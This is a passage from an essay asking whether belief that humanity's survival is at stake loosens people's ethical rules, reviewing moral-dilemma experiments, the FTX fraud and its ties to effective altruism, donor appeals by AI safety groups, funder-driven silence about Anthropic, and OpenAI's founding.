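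That record may still be a poor guide to what a group will do when it thinks humanity's survival is at stake. A calculating group has good reason to keep its promises while the stakes are moderate and save its one betrayal for that moment. Christiano's test is meant to address this problem, because a group that applied it would consider the harm of being known to betray people at exactly such moments, but outsiders cannot see whether anyone is applying it.

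*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* proposes the more drastic solution of becoming someone who no longer calculates whether breaking a rule is worth it. People find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect a reputation, and they trust friends more when the friendship doesn't depend on usefulness. The essay also suggests that integrity adopted purely for its consequences may not reassure anyone.

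Supporters of the proposal should admit that a person who truly cannot bring herself to lie will also refuse in the rare case where lying would prevent a catastrophe. With the invented numbers above, she misses 90 justified breaches and avoids 1,998 wrongful ones. That is much better overall if missing a justified breach does as much harm as committing a wrongful one, but worse if wrongful breaches do almost no harm. She also has to become this kind of person before she is tempted, because afterwards every reason for keeping an exception will look good to her.

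## Do experiments show that high stakes or moral conviction loosen people's rules?

Psychologists use hypothetical cases to measure how readily people decide that an emergency justifies breaking a rule. They give volunteers short stories in which someone must die so that others live, then change the numbers to see when people accept breaking the rule. Many of the stories are variations on the footbridge dilemma, which Yudkowsky discussed, where pushing one man in front of a train would save five people. Most people say that pushing him would be wrong.

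### Raising the number of lives

In one story from Nichols and Mallon's *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (2006), a virus will kill billions of people unless someone pushes a man to his death. Bartels (2008) reports in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* that 68 per cent of participants said pushing him would break a moral rule, but only 24 per cent said it would be wrong all things considered. At least 44 per cent must therefore have thought the act broke a rule but was acceptable, which is how a threshold deontologist would answer. This is the closest result here to an extinction case, but it rests on a single story in which the push is sure to work.

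Bartels ran a milder test on 71 undergraduates, who each answered 14 dilemmas. In one, a crying baby will give away a group hiding from soldiers unless someone smothers her. The group at risk numbered either 6 or 20. On a scale from 0 (certain not to do the harm) to 1 (certain to do it), the average answer rose from 0.45 with the smaller group to 0.54 with the larger one. A third version kept the group at 6 but added a graphic line about the victim, such as the baby struggling to breathe, and the average fell to 0.37. The graphic line therefore lowered people's willingness to do harm about as much as the larger group raised it. Most of the breaches that critics allege in AI safety, such as giving a legislator a slanted report, harm their victims in much less vivid ways.

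In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 110 online volunteers whether a man should kill bystanders to save others from a terrorist attack. Each volunteer saw one version of the case, and the numbers killed and saved differed between versions. Killing one person to save a hundred was favoured by 80 per cent, killing one to save two by 48 per cent, and killing 99 to save 100 by 27 per cent. The version people saw accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in their answers, a large effect for the field. A strict consequentialist would approve of all three plans and an absolutist would reject them all, so the pattern fits people who follow a rule up to some threshold.

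People's threshold for accepting killing seems to depend on the ratio of lives saved to lives taken. In two further tests, with 135 and 129 people, killing 100 to save 200 was about as acceptable as killing one to save two. These samples were too small to rule out a modest effect of the absolute numbers. If people do judge by the ratio, most would presumably allow a lie that prevented extinction, because its ratio would be enormous.

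Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill-Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, tested whether a high ratio of lives saved to lives taken also makes the decision easier. A popular theory holds that people need effortful thought to overcome their revulsion at killing, so they should accept fewer killings when they are distracted or hurried. In three experiments, distraction and time pressure stopped making a difference once the ratio was high enough, such as 500 people saved by one death. If so, people can conclude that a huge threat overrides a rule without much deliberation. The finding is shaky, though, because later researchers have had trouble reproducing the basic effects of distraction and time pressure that a high ratio supposedly cancels.

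Ryazanov and colleagues also object that in some of the stories everyone will die if nobody acts, including the person who would be killed, so the victim loses only a little time. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn whether people will sacrifice someone who would otherwise live. But these stories match the case of extinction, where a legislator whom an advocate deceives would otherwise die with everyone else. People may find it easier to wrong someone they are also trying to save.

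### When the danger is only probable

In the scenarios so far, people were certain to die unless someone acted, but nobody can be certain of deaths from AI. Ryazanov and colleagues asked another 603 people about a less certain threat, a missile heading for a house. A man can destroy it with a rocket, but the explosion will kill people in a field below. As the researchers lowered the chance that the missile would hit, they enlarged the threatened group to keep the expected number of lives saved the same. For example, killing one person might save two people from certain death or spare 200 people a 1 per cent risk of death.

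| Chance that the missile would hit | Share who favoured firing the rocket |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 40 per cent |

Someone who decided by expected value would give the same answer in every row. Most people become less willing to break the rule as the danger becomes less likely, so they do not accept the reasoning that a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs almost any wrong. But 60 per cent still favoured the killing at a 10 per cent risk, and some AI safety researchers put the chance of catastrophe higher than that. The rocket was also certain to work, whereas a misleading report to a committee might not prevent a catastrophe.

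Uncertainty about the harm had no such effect. When Ryazanov and colleagues told 616 participants that the rocket might kill people, rather than that it would, support depended on the expected number of deaths and hardly at all on the probability of those deaths.

Trémolière and colleagues (2012), in *Mortality salience and morality*, found that people who had been thinking about death became less willing to kill one person to save several. If the same is true of people who think about extinction for work, their work should make them stricter about their rules. But the finding may not hold, because a large multi-laboratory project later failed to reproduce a well-known effect of similar reminders of death.

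The second result points towards looser rules. In preregistered experiments published in 2020, Berman and Kupor compared choices in which people could avoid doing harm with choices in which they could not. People look unfavourably on a plan that feeds 500 families by razing an acre of rainforest when the alternative feeds 100 families and fells nothing. When every option does some damage, they readily accept the same sort of trade for a larger benefit. An executive who believes that somebody will build dangerous AI whatever he does sees himself as facing the second kind of choice, and may therefore judge his own part more leniently.

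### Conviction and fair procedure

People can also break rules for a cause because they are certain it is right, without calculating the consequences. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) defines a moral conviction as an attitude that a person sees as grounded in a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. People regard such attitudes as objectively true, and authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on them.

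Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, studied how moral conviction affects people's respect for procedure. They first asked 61 students about criminal trials. The students strongly agreed that justice requires convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, averaging above 7 on a nine-point scale. They were lukewarm, averaging 5.1, about accepting that some guilty people go free for lack of proof.

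Another 136 students read one of twelve versions of a newspaper story about a murder trial. Skitka and Houston varied whether readers knew the defendant was guilty or innocent, whether the police and court had behaved properly, and what the verdict was. Readers who knew the truth judged the outcome fair if the verdict matched it, even when the investigation and trial had been unfair. In a second study, readers who knew the defendant was guilty thought his death equally fair whether a court sentenced him to death or a vigilante killed him. Proper procedure mattered only to readers who could not tell whether the defendant was guilty.

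Only about eleven students read each of the twelve versions, so the study could have missed a real difference. Skitka and Mullen's survey of a national random sample of Americans supports the same conclusion. It asked about Elián González, a young Cuban boy whom federal agents seized from relatives in Miami in 2000 to return him to his father. After the raid, people's views of how fairly the authorities had handled the case depended mainly on how strongly they had felt about the right outcome. Their earlier opinion of whether the government was acting fairly made almost no additional difference.

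In these studies people judged other people's conduct, whereas Mullen and Nadler (2008) measured what people did themselves. Participants with a strong moral conviction read about a trial verdict that either supported or went against it, and those who read the opposing verdict were more likely to keep a borrowed pen. In a second experiment, people who recalled somebody else's moral violation cheated more on a task than people who recalled their own or a neutral event. Stealing a pen doesn't advance any cause, so these people were not breaking a rule for the greater good. They had probably lost some respect for rules in general. An AI safety researcher who has watched a company break its promises might come to care less about keeping her own for the same reason.

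Studies have also linked moral conviction to unaccepted tactics and approval of violence. *Does crossing a moral line justify collective means?* (2022) concludes that seeing a moral violation motivates people to join both accepted and unaccepted forms of collective action, partly by making their moral conviction more salient. Neuroscientists at the University of Chicago scanned volunteers' brains while they judged political violence. According to UChicago News, the scans suggested that people with strong convictions had no violent impulse to restrain, because they saw the violence as socially valuable. Brain scans are uncertain evidence of people's reasons, and approving of violence on a screen is very different from committing it. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025), a review of this research, also credits conviction with benevolent collective action.

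A more basic limit is that people can have convictions about rules as well as outcomes. The trial studies gave readers a strong view about who should go to prison, but not an equally strong one about how the police should behave. An activist who regards honesty as sacred has both kinds of conviction, and none of these experiments shows which one the activist would follow when they conflict.

### How a good cause might excuse a bad act

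Albert Bandura, a Stanford psychologist, thought that people who do wrong usually keep their moral standards but avoid feeling guilty, which he called moral disengagement. The methods he listed include using soft words for the act, blaming the victim and passing responsibility to a superior. Moral justification, in which a person describes a harm as service to a higher purpose, fits existential risk best. A charity director who drops a hostile review and calls it "keeping the message clear" for humanity's sake would be using both soft words and moral justification.

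Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires. In 2014, Gianluca Gini and colleagues pooled 27 samples of children and teenagers and found a modest correlation, about 0.28, between aggression and moral disengagement, which means making excuses for harmful behavior. Some of the children may have made those excuses only after they hit someone.

Police work offers a closer parallel, because rules can stand in the way of convicting criminals. Criminologists speak of "noble cause corruption" when officers plant evidence or lie in court to convict people they believe are guilty. In 1994 the Mollen Commission, which had investigated the New York police, described officers who falsified testimony about searches and arrests and saw little wrong with it. But arrests also brought overtime pay, so these officers might have lied without any noble cause. Inquiries and interviews cannot separate the two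 motives, and experimenters cannot randomly assign some officers to care more about justice.

Moral licensing is the idea that people feel freer to do wrong after doing good. In a 2009 experiment by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues, students who had written about themselves in flattering moral terms then pledged less to charity. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried to replicate this work three times and reported in 2014 that they found no effect. A year later they pooled 91 licensing studies with about 7,400 participants and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. But journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, and when Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, the estimate fell to between zero and about 0.2.

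Moral licensing would explain little here even if the effect were reliable, because it doesn't depend on the stakes. If taking a pay cut to work on AI safety made people careless about rules, taking a pay cut to hand out malaria nets should do the same.

### Who is willing to harm

In studies of moral dilemmas, people with antisocial traits such as psychopathy are more likely to accept killing one person to save several, as the Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* notes. This result has long been awkward because hardly anyone thinks that psychopaths care most about the general welfare.

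The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* introduced, measures two traits separately. Five items cover impartial beneficence, the belief that everyone's well-being counts equally and that people should make real sacrifices for strangers. One of these items is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could help others a great deal. The other four items cover instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for the good of more. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* gives the full wording of these four. One is that it is acceptable to torture an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. Another is that political oppression is acceptable "for a short, limited period" if nothing else would secure people's well-being.

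*Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* compared 61 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 58 similar people who had not. Each extra point on impartial beneficence, or equal concern for all of humanity, was associated with 65 per cent higher odds of being a donor. Scores on instrumental harm, or willingness to harm individuals for the greater good, made no detectable difference (the odds ratio was 0.97, where 1 means no relation). This is some evidence against a common public suspicion of effective altruists, that people who care equally about all of humanity will harm individuals to save it.

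The first result partly reflects how beneficence was measured, since one of the five items is about whether people should feel obliged to donate a kidney. The second is more informative but imprecise. The odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.36, so the donors could be somewhat more or less willing to harm than other people.

Kidney donors and effective altruists are different groups, though a few people belong to both. No published study seems to compare effective altruists with similar people outside the movement on both halves of the scale. In the movement's own surveys, most respondents lean towards consequentialism, usually utilitarianism, but that group includes both people who would agree with the torture item and people who would reject it.

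As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether AI safety workers become more willing to break rules as the stakes rise. Nor does anyone seem to have tested people with the same rule and the same temptation to break it, changing only whether the threat was extinction. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public a related question, how bad extinction would be, but did not ask what people may do to prevent it. Most people saw a bigger difference between peace and a disaster that kills 80 per cent of humanity than between that disaster and extinction. This result is a reason not to use the general public to study how AI safety workers would behave, since many people in AI safety think losing the last 20 per cent would matter enormously.

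### From answers to conduct

Even a perfect questionnaire would not show what people actually do. BPS's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour* (2018) reported on a study by Dries Bostyn and colleagues at Ghent University. The researchers told participants that five mice were about to receive an electric shock and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked, but the participants didn't know that. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to choose not to press it as people who faced it.

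On that evidence, surveys might understate how readily people do harm for a greater good. But the experiment involved harming mice, so it didn't test whether people would harm colleagues or voters, or break a promise. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* mentions a similar gap in hypothetical dilemmas, where people choose to sacrifice someone more often than they call the sacrifice acceptable. The same paper describes an experiment in which participants went along more readily with a majority that refused to do harm than with one that favoured it. A person tempted to break a rule might therefore hold back if most of her colleagues would. This matters because participants in most dilemma studies answer alone, while staff at a charity or company usually decide together.

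Killing is also a much graver wrong than lying or breaking a promise. People who would kill one stranger to save a hundred would presumably lie for far less, so the dilemmas may overstate how high the stakes must be before people lie. They also leave out most of what makes real lies damaging. In the missile story, nobody has to deal with the victims again, and the decision doesn't make other people's warnings less credible. Together, the experiments make it plausible that extreme stakes loosen people's rules, but they give no usable estimate of how much.

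### An experiment on the people in question

A direct test would need a real temptation, a rule that participants had already accepted, and a comparison group. Researchers could recruit people who work in AI safety and, as a comparison group, people who work on AI policy but think extinction very unlikely. A month beforehand, a survey would record whether participants accept the rule by asking both groups, among many other things, whether someone who summarises evidence should always include criticism.

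Each participant would then write a one-page brief for a panel that decides whether a project receives a real $5,000 grant. The instructions would require them to include every reviewer's comments, and one review would be hostile. A random half of each group would write about a project to lower the risk of extinction from AI, and the other half about a project to stop AI-enabled fraud. The researchers would count how many people left out the hostile review and ask each of them to write a private note about their choices the same day. The panel would know about the experiment, so nobody would be misled about where the money should go.

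If the AI safety workers dropped the review more often for the extinction project, and the other group did not, belief in the stakes would be the most likely cause. If both groups dropped it equally often for both projects, ordinary advocacy would explain the omissions. Additional participants could receive a personal bonus of a few hundred dollars if their project won. If they dropped the review as often for the money as others did for humanity's survival, that would give some support to the suspicion that talk of the stakes is a pretext.

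The study would have to be large. Suppose that 10 per cent of participants omit the review in general, and 20 per cent of AI safety workers do so for the extinction project. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference between the groups, the researchers would need about 340 people in each of the four conditions, before adding any bonuses. Nearly 700 of them would have to work in AI safety, a small field where people would soon hear about the experiment.

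A $5,000 grant also matters far less than a decision that someone believes will settle humanity's future. People who include the hostile review when the stakes are low might still suppress one when they think the stakes are that high. No ethics board would let researchers convince participants that humanity's future depends on their choices, but some donors and founders have believed this about their own.

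## Was money for the cause raised and handled by looser rules?

Sam Bankman-Fried thought a great deal depended on his choices. In 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT interested in animal welfare, MacAskill told him over lunch that he might do more good by getting rich and giving the money away than by working for a charity. Effective altruists call this earning to give. Bankman-Fried became a trader, founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017, and opened the exchange FTX in 2019. By early 2022 he was a multibillionaire on paper and one of the largest donors to existential risk work.

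### How customers' money reached Alameda

An exchange holds its customers' money while they trade, and FTX told customers that it kept theirs safe and did not invest it. But Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX and ran its technology, testified that some deposits "went into Alameda's bank account instead", according to Judge Parker's opinion on Bankman-Fried's appeal, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). The opinion also describes how Wang and Bankman-Fried wrote code into FTX that let Alameda withdraw unlimited amounts and gave it a $65 billion line of credit. A customer who had deposited $1,000 would still see $1,000 on her screen after Alameda had spent it, and would notice a problem only if many customers tried to withdraw at once.

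Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022. Alameda's net assets fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders began recalling their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been in a relationship with Bankman-Fried, testified that he told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. Customers' money also paid for unrelated investments, property, political donations and what Parker calls "a lavish lifestyle". On 2 November a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy.

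A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. The following March, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Ellison, Wang and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, pleaded guilty and testified against him. Ellison got two years in prison, and the other two avoided prison. Ryan Salame, an executive who pleaded guilty but did not testify, got seven and a half years for campaign-finance and money-transmission offences.

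Bankman-Fried has lost every challenge so far. Kaplan refused him a new trial in April 2026, and the appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that in September he asked the Supreme Court to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in cases like his and whether the forfeiture is constitutional. That petition appears to be still pending. He has also asked President Trump for a pardon. White points out in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that Bankman-Fried oddly applied for one that takes effect after a sentence ends, which would restore rights such as voting but not release him. Trump has expressed reluctance to pardon him at all.

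### What the cause received

The FTX Future Fund, the part of his philanthropy closest to AI safety, opened in February 2022. It planned to spend at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion, on improving humanity's long-term prospects. Its areas of interest included AI, pandemics, forecasting and relations between great powers. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. It gave more than a hundred people budgets to make grants largely on their own judgement. This process was looser than the one most foundations use, but the fund announced it openly.

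That September the fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially raise or lower its estimates of AI risk. Staff who wanted to exaggerate the danger would probably not have offered to pay for arguments that it was smaller.

The $160 million is about 2 per cent of the $8 billion that customers lost. FTX had agreed to pay almost as much, $135 million over 19 years, to put its name on a basketball arena in Miami. These figures count against the idea that Bankman-Fried stole to fund AI safety. They count less against the idea that he took the money to rescue a fortune he meant to give away later, because on that view keeping Alameda in business also served charity.

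### Ellison's account

Ellison gave the most direct evidence that Bankman-Fried's moral views affected how he ran the business. She told the jury that he was a utilitarian who thought utilitarianism couldn't justify rules against lying and stealing, and that he believed "the only moral rule that mattered was doing whatever would maximize utility". She said that working with him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". When she joined Alameda, she would not have believed that she would send lenders false balance sheets or take customers' money, but she grew more comfortable with it over time.

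She had reason to tell the story this way, because she hoped for a lighter sentence and a defendant who picked up bad ideas from her boss seems less guilty than one who thought of the crime herself. Parker attributes the change in her to the way Bankman-Fried managed the two companies, which could include pressure from a superior as well as philosophy. But she had little need to invent his utilitarianism, since he had described himself in similar terms for years.

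Bankman-Fried seemed to undercut her account before she gave it. Days after the bankruptcy, Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who knew him through effective altruism, asked him in private messages whether the ethics talk had mostly been a front. He said yes, then added that a lot of it was, but not all. Many people concluded that he had never cared about doing good and had used charity to make a risky business look respectable, which would make this a case of pretext.

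The rest of the conversation makes that reading less certain. In an earlier interview he had told Piper that people should not do unethical things to pay for good causes. When she reminded him of this, he said it wasn't really true. So the front may have been his public respect for ordinary rules rather than his wish to do good. If so, the messages support Ellison. He later said he had meant the image-polishing that companies do. By then he was facing a criminal investigation, and his explanations after the collapse deserve little weight either way.

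### Risk, greed and missing controls

Some people explain the fraud by Bankman-Fried's extraordinary appetite for risk, which came partly from his ethics. Suppose a man with $1 billion can bet it all on a fair coin, and will have $2.2 billion if he wins and nothing if he loses. The average result is $1.1 billion. If he wants the money for himself, he should refuse, because a second billion would barely improve his life. A donor might accept if he thinks the second billion will save as many lives as the first. Bankman-Fried defended this kind of reasoning in interviews in 2022.

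Bankman-Fried took expected-value reasoning much further than most effective altruists would. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him that year about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world, by creating a second Earth, and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. After ten rounds the expected value is about 22 per cent higher than at the start (1.02¹⁰), but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. Ellison testified that he had discussed a similar coin flip with her. Someone who would accept these odds is maximising expected utility, and it is hard to say his main concern is preventing extinction.

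An appetite for risk doesn't explain the lying, though, because a gambler can bet his own money or tell his investors the odds. At sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried knew his conduct was wrong and had underestimated the risk of getting caught, according to LeoDex's *Sam Bankman-Fried's 25-year FTX fraud sentence upheld on appeal*. Either a selfish thief or a naive consequentialist could have made that miscalculation.

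Greed explains the property and luxury, and ambition explains much else. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried gave himself a 5 per cent chance of becoming president of the United States. The company also had hardly any controls. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had earlier overseen the remains of Enron, said he had never seen such a complete failure of controls. FTX had no proper board oversight and no reliable list of its bank accounts, so nobody could stop its founder from moving money, whatever his reasons.

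In his defence, Bankman-Fried told the jury that he had not defrauded anyone. He said he had believed that Alameda owned about $10 billion more than it owed, even after counting its $8 billion debt to FTX, and so could repay the customers. He said his biggest mistake was not having a team to manage risk. Testimony from Can Sun, FTX's former general counsel, makes it hard to believe that Bankman-Fried was honestly confused. Sun testified that Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for the missing money and was "not surprised at all" when Sun replied that the facts did not support any.

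His lawyers did not argue that a good cause excused taking the money, and the law would not have allowed that defense. Kaplan told the jury that if Bankman-Fried had deceived customers to deprive them of their money, even temporarily, an honest belief that they would eventually benefit was no excuse. Under fraud law, good results do not excuse such deception, but Bankman-Fried has argued ever since that results should count. Some of his investments did turn out well, and FTX's early stake in Anthropic helped substantially to repay customers, as White notes. But the customers had never agreed to bear the risk that his investments would fail.

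### What the four-part test finds

Bankman-Fried passes the first two parts of the test only on a generous reading. He had stated the rules publicly, to customers and to Piper, and he broke them. But if Ellison is right, he had never accepted them in private, so he was not relaxing his own rules.

Ellison fits the definition of norm relaxation better than Bankman-Fried does. By her own account, she began with ordinary scruples about lying and lost them over several years. But the third part of the test requires that she cited the stakes at the time, and the evidence that she did is weak. In notes from 2022 headed "Things Sam Is Freaking Out About", she listed his worries, such as bad press, hedging and buying shares in Snapchat's parent company. No well-known evidence from the trial shows either of them writing, in the weeks when they took the money, that humanity's future required it.

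Comparing Bankman-Fried with other wealthy founders also points to ordinary causes. Alex Mashinsky, who did not claim to be saving the world, founded Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that collapsed in the same summer that Alameda's loans were falling due. He told customers that their deposits were safe, later pleaded guilty to fraud, and was sentenced to 12 years in prison. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies Good Ventures, shares many of Bankman-Fried's concerns and has given far more, but has not been accused of anything comparable. These cases are too few for a statistical conclusion, but they show that belief in high stakes was neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of fraud.

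Even if his ethics did contribute, his stated aim was to maximise utility in general, and AI risk was one part of that. A utilitarian who cared only about farm animals could have reasoned the same way. The case is therefore much better evidence about naive consequentialism than about how fear of AI affects people.

### What the movement's leaders knew and did

The Future Fund's staff and MacAskill, its unpaid adviser, resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They said they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business that paid for their grants. The next day, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that if FTX had committed fraud, those involved had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. "A clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning," he added, pointing to passages where he and others had said so before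 the scandal. He also wrote that some of Bankman-Fried's goodwill came from association with ideas that MacAskill had spent his career promoting, and that he was ashamed if that goodwill had helped to launder fraud.

The statement described the movement's written principles fairly, but it did not settle whether the movement's leaders had ignored signs that Bankman-Fried did not share them. Charlotte Alter reported in Time in March 2023 that the leaders had received repeated warnings. In 2018 a large part of Alameda's staff had left after a dispute with him. Some of them told senior effective altruists, including MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, that he was dishonest, ignored basic business practices and had inappropriate relationships with staff. None of these former colleagues said they had foreseen a fraud on this scale, and FTX did not yet exist when they left.

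Despite the warnings, MacAskill offered in March 2022 to put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk, who was then thinking about buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was dedicated to the long-term future of humanity. The messages later came out in litigation. In that reply, MacAskill offered devotion to the cause as a reason to trust someone with money. If leaders do this regularly, a belief in high stakes can loosen a movement's standards even when nobody lies.

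There are less damning explanations. The 2018 dispute was between business partners who had fallen out, and outsiders might reasonably have been unsure whom to believe. Professional investors with far more access also missed the fraud. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital wrote off more than $200 million. The prospect of a large return was apparently enough to make its partners incurious too, even though they did not think FTX would save humanity.

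Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. The charity reported that Mintz had found no evidence that its staff or trustees knew about the fraud. It published only a short summary, and the finding was narrow, since leaders who knew nothing about the fraud could still have handled the earlier warnings badly. Britain's Charity Commission separately investigated how the trustees had protected the charity, and in 2024 found that they had acted properly after the collapse. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked on the EA Forum that year why the movement had still not fully investigated what its leaders had known and what they should have done differently.

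Effective Ventures decided to split up so that its projects would have their own boards, which reduced the number of decisions that depended on a few well-connected trustees. It also agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022. Bankruptcy law can force charities to return such money, so this repayment is only modest evidence that the group acted on principle. The Alignment Research Center, Christiano's research group, announced that it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. This is stronger evidence, because a group that cared only about lowering the risk from AI would have looked for a legal way to keep the grant.

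MacAskill later argued that the fraud probably didn't result from careful calculation. In interviews in 2024 he cited Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who had corresponded with dozens of convicted executives and found that most had given their crimes surprisingly little thought. This explanation fits the chaos at FTX, but it is also convenient for MacAskill, whose ideas people were blaming. And it doesn't fully answer Ellison, who described a gradual loss of scruples, because someone who has stopped believing in a rule against lying may break it without calculating anything.

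### Appeals to donors

A more ordinary way for charities to bend the rules for money is to exaggerate the problem or what a gift will do about it. AI safety groups have an obvious temptation to do this because donors cannot check whether a gift lowered the risk of extinction, but well-documented cases are scarce.

The best-known example is a 2009 talk by Anna Salamon, who then worked at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). She estimated that $100 of funding for work to prevent AI catastrophe would save something like 800 lives, or eight per dollar. If she meant people alive at the time, about 6.8 billion, each dollar would have to lower the risk of extinction by a little more than one in a billion. At that rate, the $519 million that Coefficient Giving committed to such work in 2024 and 2025 would have cut the risk by about 61 percentage points, far more than people in the field believe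 it did.

The rate could have been higher in 2009, when almost nobody worked on the problem and the first researchers could choose the most valuable projects. Salamon also presented the figure as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so listeners could see how rough it was. It looks like an overconfident guess, and there is no sign that she thought it was false. If she had also counted future generations, a far smaller effect on the risk would have produced the same number, so a donor can learn very little from such figures.

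A clearer case of deception comes from the part of effective altruism concerned with poverty rather than extinction. In 2007 Karnofsky, who had just co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, promoted it on internet forums under false names. His eagerness to promote a new organisation was enough to lead him to deceive people. GiveWell's board demoted and fined him, a stricter response than many companies would have made, and the organisation still lists the episode on its public page of mistakes.

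MIRI's later behaviour also suggests that it wouldn't say just anything to raise money. In 2020 it told supporters that the main research programme it had started three years earlier had largely failed. Its leaders had become more convinced that everyone was going to die, but it then held no public fundraiser until 2025 because it had enough money in reserve.

### Keeping quiet to keep a grant

Donors can also influence what a safety group is willing to say. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, scientists, lawyers and technology figures signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had also signed. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, reported that some safety groups supported the statement in private but feared that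 signing would hurt their relationships or funding.

This account of other people's motives comes only from Hendrycks, who wanted their signatures. In 2023 he also became an adviser to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. A group that declines to sign a colleague's statement may find it easier to mention its funders than to say it dislikes the wording. The statement accuses Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power", and someone could share the worry about Anthropic's safety pledges without believing that.

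The fear he describes is still plausible, and a charity's director could feel it without being threatened. Good Ventures, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, stopped funding several areas in 2024, so grantees know that support can end. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. A public offering would turn much of that wealth into money they can donate, and safety groups are natural recipients.

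Suppose a research group has a budget of $4 million, and 70 per cent comes from donors with friends at Anthropic or investments in it. If signing the statement made those donors even 10 percentage points less likely to renew, the group would lose an expected $280,000, while its signature would add one name to a long list. Staying silent is an easy choice for any single group, but if 30 groups make it, the public will think the field has far fewer doubts about Anthropic than it does.

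The list of people who signed gives weak support to Hendrycks's claim. It includes Nate Soares of MIRI and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave Tegmark's institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it has not had to rely on the field's usual funders since. This is what one would expect if money kept others from signing. But both men had long opposed the race to build superintelligence and would probably have signed no matter who paid their salaries.

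Silence of this kind doesn't necessarily break any rule, because a group can promise to be honest without promising to sign every statement it agrees with. It would break its promise if it falsely told a journalist that it had no concerns about Anthropic, or removed a criticism from a report to please a donor. Hendrycks describes groups that held back, but his account, as far as it goes, includes no example of a group lying.

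Grantees can be cautious about offending their funders without any fear of extinction. In 2017 the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank that had received large sums from Google and its chairman Eric Schmidt, parted with a team of researchers soon after their leader, Barry Lynn, praised a European fine against Google. New America denied that Google was the reason. Lynn's subject was monopoly, and a think tank that studies monopoly needs money for salaries just as one that studies AI does. The director of an AI safety group may well tell herself that losing a grant would endanger humanity, but the director of a food bank can tell herself something similar about the families it feeds.

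## Did OpenAI's mission serve to excuse secrecy and pressure on critics?

OpenAI also began as a charity that relied on donors. Altman, Elon Musk and a small group of researchers launched it in December 2015, believing that humanity's future might depend on who built superhuman AI first. In February 2015, Altman had written in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman AI could "destroy every human in the universe", while an engineered virus was a more certain danger but unlikely to do so.

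In May Altman asked Musk whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and answered "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. People can use this argument to excuse a great deal, because anything that slows the lab down seems to help a less trustworthy rival. The exchange comes from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog posts.

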